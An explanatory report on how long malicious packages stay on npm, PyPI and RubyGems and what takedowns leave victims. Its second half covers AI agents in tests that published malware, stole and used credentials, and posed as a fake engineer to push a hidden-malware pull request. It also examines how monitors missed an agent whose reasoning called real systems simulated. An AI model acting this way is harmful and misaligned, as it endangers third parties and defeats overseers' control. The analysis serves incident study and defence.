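An advisory is a public record that names the malicious package and its affected versions. GitHub publishes advisories for npm malware, and OSV, a public database, combines them with records from other sources. OSV's *MAL-2026-997* (2026), for example, is based on reports from Amazon and GitHub about one npm package. By May 2026, OSV held about 226,000 records of malicious packages on npm and PyPI.

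The registries can't send these warnings to the people affected, because nobody needs an account to install a public package. They have at most a network address, which may belong to a build service with thousands of customers. Many of B's users installed it as a dependency of A and wouldn't recognise its name in a news report.

In practice, a victim finds out by running a tool such as `npm audit`, which compares a project's packages with the advisories. This works only if the project still lists the bad release. If a build server installed B 0.0.4 at noon, had its passwords stolen, and deleted its files at 12:05, it may still pass every later check.

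The tool also can't flag a package unless an advisory exists for it. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, October 2026) reported on eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. According to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026), the public advisories didn't cover all the threats. If npm removes a package and nobody writes an advisory, new users are safe, but a company with an old copy gets a clean result from its audit.

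Advisories can also be late. *Flagged-first week 2026-W35* (2026), by PkgRadar, which sells a package scanner, counts 216 malicious packages that PkgRadar flagged in one week of August. It flagged 51% of them before the public advisory, with a median lead of one day and a longest lead of 48 days. PkgRadar benefits from making advisories look slow, and the registry may have removed some of these packages before anyone wrote the advisory. The figures therefore give a rough idea of how long a company that relies on advisories might wait, but not of how long the packages were available.

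### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

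Release 1.82.8 also installed a file called litellm_init.pth. Python reads .pth files whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if the user's program never used LiteLLM. Toda and Mori's agents would probably have missed this file because they read only a package's setup file, its main file and the Python files that the main file loads.

LiteLLM's notice and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), a later account by the company's founders, both give an exposure window of about 40 minutes. PyPI's timeline is much longer, with 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes to the quarantine, or 2 hours 32 minutes in total after rounding. LiteLLM dates the first upload to 10:39 UTC, so the quarantine would have begun at about 13:11.

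PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI controls the records and its download count fits the longer window better. People downloaded the two releases more than 119,000 times, but all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 installations a minute, or only 68,000 in 40 minutes. LiteLLM is also more cautious in its instructions than in its estimate, warning that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

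PyPI estimated from these numbers that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. This figure resembles the share f in the earlier worked example, but it is based on installations instead of projects, so a busy build server counts many times. The estimate may also be somewhat high, because around midday on a Tuesday in Europe is busier than the weekly average.

Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM gives a number of victims in these reports, and the 119,000 downloads include downloads by scanners and mirrors. According to LiteLLM, customers who ran its official container image never received the bad releases because the image pins its dependencies to exact versions.

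PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, including one from Callum McMahon. According to Willison (2026), McMahon used Anthropic's model Claude to confirm the malware in an isolated container, and Claude also suggested which PyPI address to write to. An AI model can therefore help a user produce a usable report sooner, but only after the user suspects a problem.

Three days later, the same attackers published malicious releases of telnyx, a package for telephone services. This time PyPI's software quarantined the package automatically, 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. The first report had arrived after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes later. This was longer than the staff had needed for LiteLLM, presumably because the software required reports from more of the trusted reporters.

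The LiteLLM quarantine also blocked safe releases. No version was available while it lasted, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. At the usual rate, each hour of quarantine would have blocked about 100,000 installations, and PyPI estimates that at least half would have been of older, safe releases. When PyPI designed the feature in 2024, it accepted this drawback because hijacks of established projects seemed rare. Quarantining a whole project still seems justified when the malware steals credentials, but blocking individual releases would be better.

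### chalk and debug

On 8 September 2025, an attacker took over Josh Junon's npm account and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and at least 16 other packages. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido noticed and messaged Junon on Bluesky about an hour after the first one appeared, according to fasterthanli.me. Junon had lost access to the account and had to write to npm to try to recover it, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025).

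Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives an exposure window of about two hours, from 13:16 to around 15:15 UTC, which is probably too short for some of the packages. The window ends close to when Junon confirmed the takeover, but Wiz also says the releases disappeared from npm a few hours after that. The debug project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025), states that npm removed the bad version "over the course of the day".

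Wiz, which monitors its customers' cloud systems, found that the code had reached at least 10% of cloud environments in that time, usually inside the merged scripts that websites send to visitors. Wiz's customers may not be typical, and a copy on a server did no harm by itself because the malware could redirect payments only from within a visitor's browser.

Thefts were reportedly minimal. Wiz concluded that the main cost was the "countless hours of work" that companies spent checking their systems.

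Some of that work may have been unnecessary. On the day of the attack, GitHub published a general malware advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-8mgj-vmr8-frr6* (2025), which told anyone with the bad version of debug to consider the computer "fully compromised" and to replace every password and key on it. A week later, the project's own advisory said that servers and developers' machines weren't affected and that only code for browsers needed rebuilding, so companies that had acted on GitHub's advisory at once had done much more than the attack required. The general wording is a sensible precaution when nobody has analysed the malware, and OSV's record for the npm package mentioned earlier uses the same sentence.

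On 13 September, five days after npm removed the bad release of debug, the package's owner published a new version with the same code as the last good one. Private registries could still have the bad release in their caches, and a higher version number would move their users to the clean code.

### fabrice

The package fabrice imitated fabric, a popular Python library for running commands on remote computers. It appeared on PyPI in March 2021 and was still there on 6 November 2024, when the security company Socket reported it. The Hacker News' *Stealing AWS Keys* (2024) reports more than 37,100 downloads. The package analysis database secure.software lists 37,804 by the time of removal and classifies all 14 versions as malicious.

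According to the code in Socket's *Malicious Python Package Typosquats Popular 'fabric' SSH Library, Exfiltrates AWS Credentials* (2024), fabrice stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service only on computers that ran neither Windows nor Linux, which in practice are mostly Macs. Reports usually describe it as a credential stealer, but on Linux it downloaded further programs into a hidden folder and ran them. On Windows it downloaded a program called chrome.exe and scheduled it to run every 15 minutes. Uninstalling fabrice would leave that program and its schedule in place.

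Socket doesn't report how many people were infected. Downloads averaged about 28 a day over three years and eight months, and many were probably automatic. Even so, if a few developers mistyped "fabric" each week, there would be hundreds of victims over that period.

### How long takedowns usually take

| Packages | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
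| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Not published |
| chalk, debug and others, September 2025 | About 2 hours, probably longer for some | Not published |
| Ten npm packages, July to October 2025 | Nearly 4 months | 9,900 |
| fabrice, 2021 to 2024 | About 3 years 8 months | 37,804 |

The ten npm packages in the table downloaded a program that stole credentials. heise online's *Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm* reports that they had been on npm since early July and were still there on 28 October.

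These cases made the news, so they don't show how long a takedown typically takes. The best figures for ordinary cases come from PyPI (2025), which processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. These figures cover every report, but PyPI seems to measure the times from when a report arrives, so fabrice could have counted as resolved within a day even after more than three years on PyPI.

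Detection time is therefore the larger unknown. Even for LiteLLM, slightly more than half of the exposure window had passed before anyone reported the malicious releases. If PyPI had quarantined them as soon as the first report arrived, they would still have been available for 79 minutes and, at an even rate, would have been downloaded about 62,000 times. For fabrice, nearly all of the delay came before the report.

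Malicious releases of popular packages seem to be caught sooner because more people might notice something odd, while an obscure package with a misspelt name may go unnoticed for years. But many people can install a bad release even if it is only available briefly. LiteLLM's two bad releases were downloaded three times as often in an afternoon as the misspelt package fabrice was in its whole existence.

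There is probably malware that nobody has found yet, which these figures can't include. The average time to detection will rise whenever somebody finds another package like fabrice.

### What removal leaves for the victims

Removing B 0.0.4 stops new installations from the registry, but the installed copies remain and the thief keeps the stolen passwords.

Attackers can use stolen credentials for weeks. According to Akamai (2026), TeamPCP, the group behind the LiteLLM attack, began its campaign on 19 March with a token it had stolen three weeks earlier from Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM checked its code with Trivy on a build server that also held its PyPI credentials, and a compromised copy of Trivy gave the attackers those credentials. Datadog Security Labs lists npm packages and the security company Checkmarx among the group's other targets before it reached PyPI. Each project could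 clean up its releases, but the attackers could continue with credentials stolen elsewhere.

A registry can revoke the credentials it issued. After Shai-Hulud, PyPI found some of its tokens in compromised repositories and revoked them as a precaution. It can't revoke an Amazon key or a database password, but it can ask other companies for help, as it did after removing a package called yocolor. The rest of that malware came from a separate web domain, so PyPI also followed up the abuse of that domain.

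The remaining repairs fall to the people who installed the release:

- They have to find out which machines installed it. Lockfiles help, but a build server may have installed the release without leaving one, so LiteLLM published scripts that search old build logs for the two version numbers.
- If the malware could steal credentials, they should replace every password, key and token that the machine could read. They should do this from a different computer, because the malware might copy the new ones too.
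- They need to look for anything the malware left behind, such as litellm_init.pth or the scheduled program from fabrice. The general advisory for debug warned that removing the package might not remove everything, so reinstalling the whole machine may be safer.
- Companies have to clear the release from their caches and private registries, then rebuild container images and website scripts. Wiz also advised them to clear affected scripts from content delivery networks.
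- Finally, someone has to check what the thief did with the credentials before they stopped working. If one of them could publish packages, the victim may have released malware without knowing it.

A small company may not have anyone who can do all this. It may also decide that a single installation was probably harmless, especially if the registry removed the release the same day.

### Whether a fast takedown reverses the release

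A release that staff remove within hours is only sometimes nearly as harmless as one that was never published. If someone uploads malware under a new name and PyPI removes it an hour later, after a few scanners have downloaded it, there may be no victims. When there are victims, faster removal reduces their number. Based on the figures above, quarantining LiteLLM an hour earlier would have prevented roughly 47,000 downloads.

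A fast takedown does very little for people who have already installed a credential stealer. The code can search a machine and send off what it finds within seconds, so victims who installed a malicious version of LiteLLM have the same repairs to make whether they installed it in the first minute or just before the takedown.

The chalk and debug attack comes closest to supporting the claim. The bad releases reached many companies within hours, but a clean rebuild repaired most of the damage, largely because the attacker had chosen to redirect cryptocurrency payments in browsers. If the same releases had carried the credential stealer found in LiteLLM, thousands of developers might still have had to replace their passwords, even if npm had removed the releases just as quickly.

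## What happened when AI agents published packages?

People planned the attacks described so far, even when a worm did most of the publishing. In 2026, AI agents published malicious packages too. One uploaded malware to PyPI, and a large group of agents flooded RubyGems. In tests by the British government, another agent tried to add malicious code to somebody else's program.

### Claude Mythos 5 on PyPI

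Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target was an invented company on a test network built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The prompt stated that everything was simulated and that the model had no internet access, but it didn't specify which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines on the test network could in fact reach the internet.

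The setup instructions the model found there were for the invented company's new programmers. If the model published a package under the unregistered name, the company's simulated staff would install it and run the model's code. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but finds it plausible that they did. Publishing the package on a sealed network would have harmed nobody.

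In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment with a timeline of the run, which lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69. It then needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it spent most of the session trying to get one. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It published three versions of the package at around action 1,400.

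The package collected information about any computer that installed it, including stored credentials, and sent it to an address the model had set up. Fifteen systems outside the exercise ran the code. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed the company's credentials to the code, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session ran out of time.

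Perhaps no ordinary developer installed the package. But running a scanner in an isolated environment protects its owner only if that environment contains nothing worth stealing, and this company's scanner was apparently set up as though PyPI packages were safe to install.

### The upload date and the removal

Anthropic's July report did not give the package's name or the day it was uploaded. Boyd, a member of an online group that searches for traces of AI agents, worked out with the help of AI that the package was probably mlflow-ui. The name resembles mlflow, a popular tool for managing machine-learning projects. Hakan (2026) explains in the newsletter *Edition 14* how he confirmed this using public download statistics and PyPI's change log. The log shows that the project was created at 11:27 UTC on Saturday 18 July 2026.

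The public advisory, OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), supports this date and lists the three versions as 2.7.1, 2.7.2 and 2.7.3. It includes an outside researcher's record from the same morning.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 | The model creates the project on PyPI | Hakan |
| 18 July, 11:43 | The advisory's publication time | OSV |
| 18 July, by about 11:45 | PyPI quarantines the project | Hakan |
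| 18 July, before about 12:30 | PyPI removes the package | Anthropic |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing old test runs and stops its cybersecurity tests | Anthropic |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds the incident | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations | Anthropic |

Anthropic's July report put the exposure window at roughly an hour. Its September assessment first put it at about 90 minutes, then a correction on 10 September reduced this to less than an hour. The package could probably be installed for even less time than that. Quarantine blocks both installations and new uploads, so if Hakan has read the log correctly, the model uploaded all three versions within 18 minutes, and most or all of the 15 systems must have installed the package in that time too.

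The statistics show 19 downloads by pip that day, slightly more than the 15 systems that ran the code, perhaps because some systems fetched more than one version. Hakan compares this with the 778,243 downloads of the real mlflow on the same day, and suggests that if one percent of those had gone to the imitation, it would have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials. That figure is far too high, because people who want mlflow type "mlflow" and existing projects already name it correctly. Another imitation package, fabrice, averaged only about 28 downloads a day. Longer exposure might well have produced some victims, but probably not thousands in one day.

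Accounts differ on what prompted the removal. Anthropic says PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper *Heute*, credits a cybersecurity expert in Vienna with discovering the malware and warning others about it.

Both accounts could be true. A person may have recognised the malware and reported it, and PyPI's software may have quarantined the project without waiting for staff, because its automatic quarantine acts on reports from trusted outsiders. The times in the table fit this explanation, since the advisory dates from about 16 minutes after the project appeared and the quarantine followed within 18. But they don't prove that this report triggered the quarantine, or that it came from Vienna. Heute's headline that the expert prevented a "digital inferno" is an exaggeration, because only scanners are thought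 to have installed the package.

Neither account describes Anthropic taking part in the removal. Anthropic found the upload six days later, in a review it ran only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic found two other incidents in that review, and the two affected organisations it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything.

### From "operational failure" to misalignment

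In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). On this view, the companies made a mistake with the network, and the model reasonably trusted what they told it.

The September assessment withdrew this judgement. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed when its only evidence was what the model had written. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The new explanation makes the incident more worrying, because sealing the test network would fix the operational failure but not the model's behaviour.

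The model had considered that the internet might be real, writing at action 81 that the registration page for PyPI "smells like the REAL internet". It then noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but decided it was fairly sure it was in a simulation. One reason was that the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took for an invented date. When security scanners later installed the package, it described the scanners as part of the exercise.

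Anthropic tested this reasoning by showing other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only 1%, described 72% as simulated, and ignored the question for the rest. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since the original model had instructions saying there was no internet, while the copies saw each piece without the earlier context. But the instructions don't explain why the model never systematically tested whether there was internet access, even while it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

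Researchers also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to the upload, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time of the upload. The model was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%). Tools meant to read a model's internal state gave weak signs of unstated doubt, which Anthropic doesn't consider decisive.

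### The resampling experiments

Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in a transcript, usually after changing something in it. Anthropic used it to find out what would have made Mythos 5 stop.

More realistic evidence did not make the model less likely to go ahead with the upload. Just before the model committed to it, researchers added details that made the systems look real, such as genuine certificate information. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. Yet it went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns whether the evidence looked real, looked fake or was unchanged. The belief that everything was simulated therefore doesn't seem to have caused the model to continue.

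One added line with an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica worked much better. In these reruns, the model never continued with its original route to the upload, and in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended on how recently the model had seen the reminder.

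| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction it has just obeyed. If the effect is general, a rule at the start of a task with nearly 2,000 actions would be weak protection. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because each rerun began after the model had already taken many harmful steps. The original prompt contained no such rule, so it is unknown whether a model that had seen one before starting would have taken those steps.

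The experiments also call for caution because a second model invented the outside systems' responses in the longer reruns, and software graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, so the fall from 90% to 40% is more informative than either number alone.

### How unusual Mythos 5 was

Anthropic then tested its models in a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and the rates for the other five models ranged from 12% to 39%.

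These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise was meant to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had also written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. A model that attacks a simulation it recognises might leave real systems alone, but Mythos 5 also judged its situation to be fake when it was acting on the real internet.

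Anthropic could not identify a single cause. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of them scored better on a test for biased reasoning.

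The run also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. When Anthropic later tested these safeguards on the transcript, the cyberattack filters triggered almost immediately because the instructions asked for an attack. Another filter, which checks the actions of Anthropic's programming agent, would have refused 66% of what Mythos 5 did. Someone using the public model would therefore have found it much harder to get the same result. But a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact would have missed the incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning kept describing them as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

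Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour and found four serious incidents, of which only Mythos 5's upload involved publishing a package. The search can't show how often an agent would publish a package if it had the chance, because many of the transcripts probably came from tests without internet access.

### The RubyGems uploads

Two months earlier, RubyGems had received far more malicious packages. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the first to 5 May and counts more than 2,000 submissions on 11 and 12 May. On 12 May the registry stopped accepting new users, and a member of its security team called the uploads a "major malicious attack". The next day RubyGems reported that the uploads had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16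 May.

The two counts may measure different things. Kitts and colleagues count the packages the agents submitted, and RubyGems gave its number while it was still dealing with the attack. The registry may have rejected other packages on arrival or removed them later.

Many of the packages fetched information from the websites of British local councils. Anyone could read this information with a browser, so security companies were puzzled about why someone would go to such trouble. Kitts and colleagues think the agents were doing tasks that required looking things up on the web. An agent that couldn't reach a website directly might publish a package to get somebody else's server to fetch the information. This is a guess, since Kitts and colleagues had no access to the agents' reasoning and say they don't know why the agents chose this method.

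The server belonged to RubyDoc.info, a website that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. The agents used the build process to run their own code. They also tried to exploit a then-unreported flaw in the registry to steal the keys that RubyGems users publish with. Others later found the flaw independently and fixed it, but Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any keys were stolen. Stealing keys would have been far more serious than publishing hundreds of packages that had no users.

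### Whether the agents were OpenAI's

Kitts and colleagues attribute the uploads to internal OpenAI agents, based on the public packages and conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. An AI-text detector rated the packages it checked as entirely machine-written. This is weak evidence of who was responsible, because people also use AI to write malware, and Kitts and colleagues accept that it doesn't point to OpenAI in particular.

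The names are better evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". Most of the names look like throwaway test labels, such as "oailamtest1". Anyone can type these letters, so they could be a joke or an attempt to blame OpenAI. But someone who wanted to embarrass the company would probably have drawn attention to the names in May, and the detailed accusation didn't come until September.

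Kitts and colleagues also connect the uploads with other activity they attribute to OpenAI's agents. They first saw those agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood of uploads began. They also report that agents used Ruby packages to attack OpenAI's own systems. If that is correct, OpenAI's agents used a similar method where the company could identify them.

This evidence makes OpenAI the most likely source but doesn't prove it. The registry described the scale of the attack in May but did not identify who was behind it. A registry can see accounts and network addresses, but not which company's model is using them. OpenAI's logs could probably confirm or rule out the attribution. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack when Kitts and colleagues published their findings on 11 September.

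The uploads disrupted other people's work, whoever ran the agents. For four days nobody could open a RubyGems account, so programmers with a first package to publish had to wait. The registry's staff had to separate malicious packages from harmless ones while more were arriving. Removing the packages and pausing registration didn't end the uploads. Kitts and colleagues found five more on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June. These were few compared with the first wave, but they suggest that whoever was responsible either hadn't noticed the agents' behaviour or hadn't managed to stop it.

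### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In late July an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an existing project, which required a person's approval. The case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

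Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

*UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for Socket, describes the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and some happened to match a real project on GitHub. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a machine inside the exercise would download this project's next release. To get its code into that release, it submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainer can accept or refuse. The pull request fixed a real bug but also contained hidden code that would download and run another program.

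Carrier Management (2026), which includes a Reuters interview, identifies the project as a network scanning program called myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student looking for projects to help with, noticed the proposal and publicly warned the maintainer that it hid malware. The agent denied this. It then opened a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree that the change was safe and press the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters that these replies made him second-guess himself.

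The agent also used false names to email files to the people involved, edited its earlier posts, and presented the malware as an accidental leftover from development. The maintainer still concluded that the proposal contained malware and closed it. SC Media also credits Demir with the warning.

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It noticed the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides a connection's origin. It ended every run within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents had broken GitHub's terms of service, and that GitHub helped the institute remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

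The conditions were unusual here too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own case Mythos 5 reached the internet by mistake, whereas the institute had deliberately given it access. The institute had also switched off the companies' filters for cyberattacks to measure what the models could do, and hadn't told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden. In the two most serious runs, an error in the prompt ruled out the target the agent was supposed to attack first, which left it without a permitted solution. That may have pushed the agent towards real projects, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

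### A maintainer's refusal and an open upload

Gooding contrasts the myNetwork case with Anthropic's. The agent on GitHub needed another person's consent and didn't get it, while the agent on PyPI needed only an account. Getting the account took more than a thousand actions, but after that the agent could upload without anyone's approval.

Whether review comes before or after publication matters most for credentials. The maintainer of myNetwork refused the code before any user could install it, so users were never exposed and there was no release to withdraw. On PyPI, the first review came after publication, when the scanners installed the package. PyPI acted unusually fast, but one company still lost its credentials.

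The refusal probably also prevented the larger of the two possible attacks. mlflow-ui was a new name that no project depended on. If the maintainer of myNetwork had accepted the change and published a release, the release would have gone to people who already used and trusted the program. With stolen credentials, the agent could have avoided the human check, as the attackers did with LiteLLM and chalk.

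Relying too much on the myNetwork result would be a mistake. The maintainer had help from a stranger who happened to be looking at the project that week, and Demir briefly doubted his own warning. The institute describes the margin as narrow in several cases. Many small projects have one maintainer and no outside reviewers. An agent can also send similar proposals to hundreds of projects with little effort, and only one tired maintainer has to accept.

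Code in a rejected change can still run. A GitHub user, apparently Demir, tested the code in an isolated container before warning the maintainer, and the test briefly gave the agent control of that container. The agent had also hidden instructions in a GitHub discussion, where people wouldn't see them but AI programming tools might read and follow them. In another run, an agent put malicious package files into its own repositories, which Dependabot was monitoring. GitHub's service processed the files, and the code ran in at least 53 of its containers without anyone's approval. The institute found no sign that the code had escaped the containers.

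## What does halting an agent achieve after it has published?

Halting an AI agent stops it from acting further but does not affect a release already on a registry. Other people's computers can still copy, install and run that release without the agent. The effect of a halt therefore depends on how early it comes and how much of the remaining harm would require further action by the agent.

### How the time scales compare

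mlflow-ui, the package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, is the best case for comparing the speeds involved, although some of the times are estimates. The upload and quarantine times come from Hakan's reconstruction. Anthropic's September assessment numbers the model's actions but doesn't give their times. However, Anthropic also writes that each run in its incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, so the average action took between 19 and 65 seconds. The estimates below assume a steady pace and count from action 1,395, when the model began publishing.

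| Event | Time after publication |
|---|---|
| The fastest mirrors can copy the files | Seconds |
| Security scanners install the package | Minutes |
| PyPI quarantines the project | About 18 minutes |
| PyPI removes the package | Less than an hour |
| The model finishes using stolen credentials | 50 minutes to 3 hours (estimate) |
| The model's session times out | 2.5 to 9 hours (estimate) |
| Anthropic finds the incident | 6 days |
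| Anthropic notifies the affected organisations | 9 days |

The model began using the stolen credentials about 60 actions after it started publishing, and continued for about a hundred more. Even at the fastest pace, most of this probably happened after PyPI had quarantined the package. The quarantine prevented new installations but couldn't stop the model from using credentials it had already stolen. Only the people running the test could have stopped it, and they didn't know about the upload.

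The UK AI Security Institute ended its test runs within an hour of an alert, but the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. The alert came only because an agent used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, so an agent that reached GitHub directly might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Discovery can also take months. In January 2026, during another test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. The model then broke into a third party's computer and changed the system's settings to make access easier. It stopped when it reached its text limit, but ending the session did not restore the settings. Anthropic found the incident in August, after its first search had missed it.

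### Three times to stop Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's timeline, Mythos 5 published the package and real machines installed it between actions 1,395 and 1,450. The model collected credentials and used them against the security company between actions 1,456 and 1,560. It worked on a second malicious package from action 1,685 until the session ended. The table shows what a halt at different points would have prevented.

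| When the model stops | Does its code run on the 15 systems? | Does it use the stolen credentials? | Can it publish a second package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before action 1,395 | No | No | No |
| At action 1,450 | Yes | No | No |
| At action 1,600 | Yes | Yes | No |
| At action 1,881, as happened | Yes | Yes | It ran out of time |

A halt before action 1,395 would have prevented all the harm from the package. About 1,300 actions, or between 7 and 24 hours, passed between the model's decision and the upload, so there was plenty of time to halt it. But an agent that already had a publishing token could have uploaded the package within minutes of thinking of it. An early halt would still have left behind any email or PyPI account the model had opened by then.

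By action 1,450 the package had been published, and the security company's scanner had probably already leaked the company's credentials. A halt then would have kept the model out of the company's live database. The company would still have had to replace its credentials, but that is much less work than finding out what an intruder did inside a database. The opportunity lasted only six actions, which take between two and six and a half minutes. A halt at action 1,500 would have come too late to prevent the break-in but could have cut it short.

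A halt at action 1,600 would have prevented only the second package. The session's time limit prevented that package anyway, so the halt would not have prevented any known harm. It would still have removed a serious risk, because nobody at Anthropic had chosen the time limit in response to the attack, and a longer session might have put another credential stealer on PyPI.

An agent can be halted early only if a person or program is monitoring it. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30, so a working classifier of this kind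 should have stopped it more than 1,300 actions before the upload.

Ending the task is safer than blocking a single action. The filter on Anthropic's programming agent, for example, blocks dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. In a small number of reruns by Anthropic, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the filter also blocked. Anthropic thinks this filter would generally have stopped the attack, but the model would have had many more chances to find a gap.

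### Whether publication defeats shutdown

Shutting down an agent can't recall information it has already published once others have copied it. On 12 May 2026 someone posted the source code of a malware framework on GitHub. According to Datadog Security Labs, GitHub seems to have removed it shortly afterwards, but other users had already made several forks, and Datadog had its own copy. If an agent had posted the code, halting it a minute later would have made no difference to those copies.

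The view is also right about self-spreading malware. If an agent released a worm such as Shai-Hulud, halting the agent would achieve almost nothing, because infected computers would keep spreading the worm. The same is true of a program that keeps running after the user deletes the package that installed it, as fabrice's program could on Windows.

The Mythos 5 package was less self-sufficient, because the model had to read the credentials that the package sent back, work out what they opened and log in. Halting the agent after publication could therefore still have prevented the worst known consequence of the upload.

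RubyGems is an even better case for a late halt, because an agent had to make each submission. Whoever was running the agents could have ended the flood by halting them, whereas the registry's pause on registrations made new programmers wait for accounts. After a halt, the registry would still have had to remove the packages already published, but there would have been far fewer of them.

A malicious release of a widely used package can be downloaded thousands of times even if it is quarantined quickly. The opposing view is that quick detection keeps most harm small. mlflow-ui seems to support this, since PyPI quarantined it in about 18 minutes and only security scanners are thought to have run it. But mlflow-ui also had a new name that no existing project used. LiteLLM's malicious releases averaged about 780 downloads a minute, so quarantining them as quickly would still have allowed about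 14,000 downloads.

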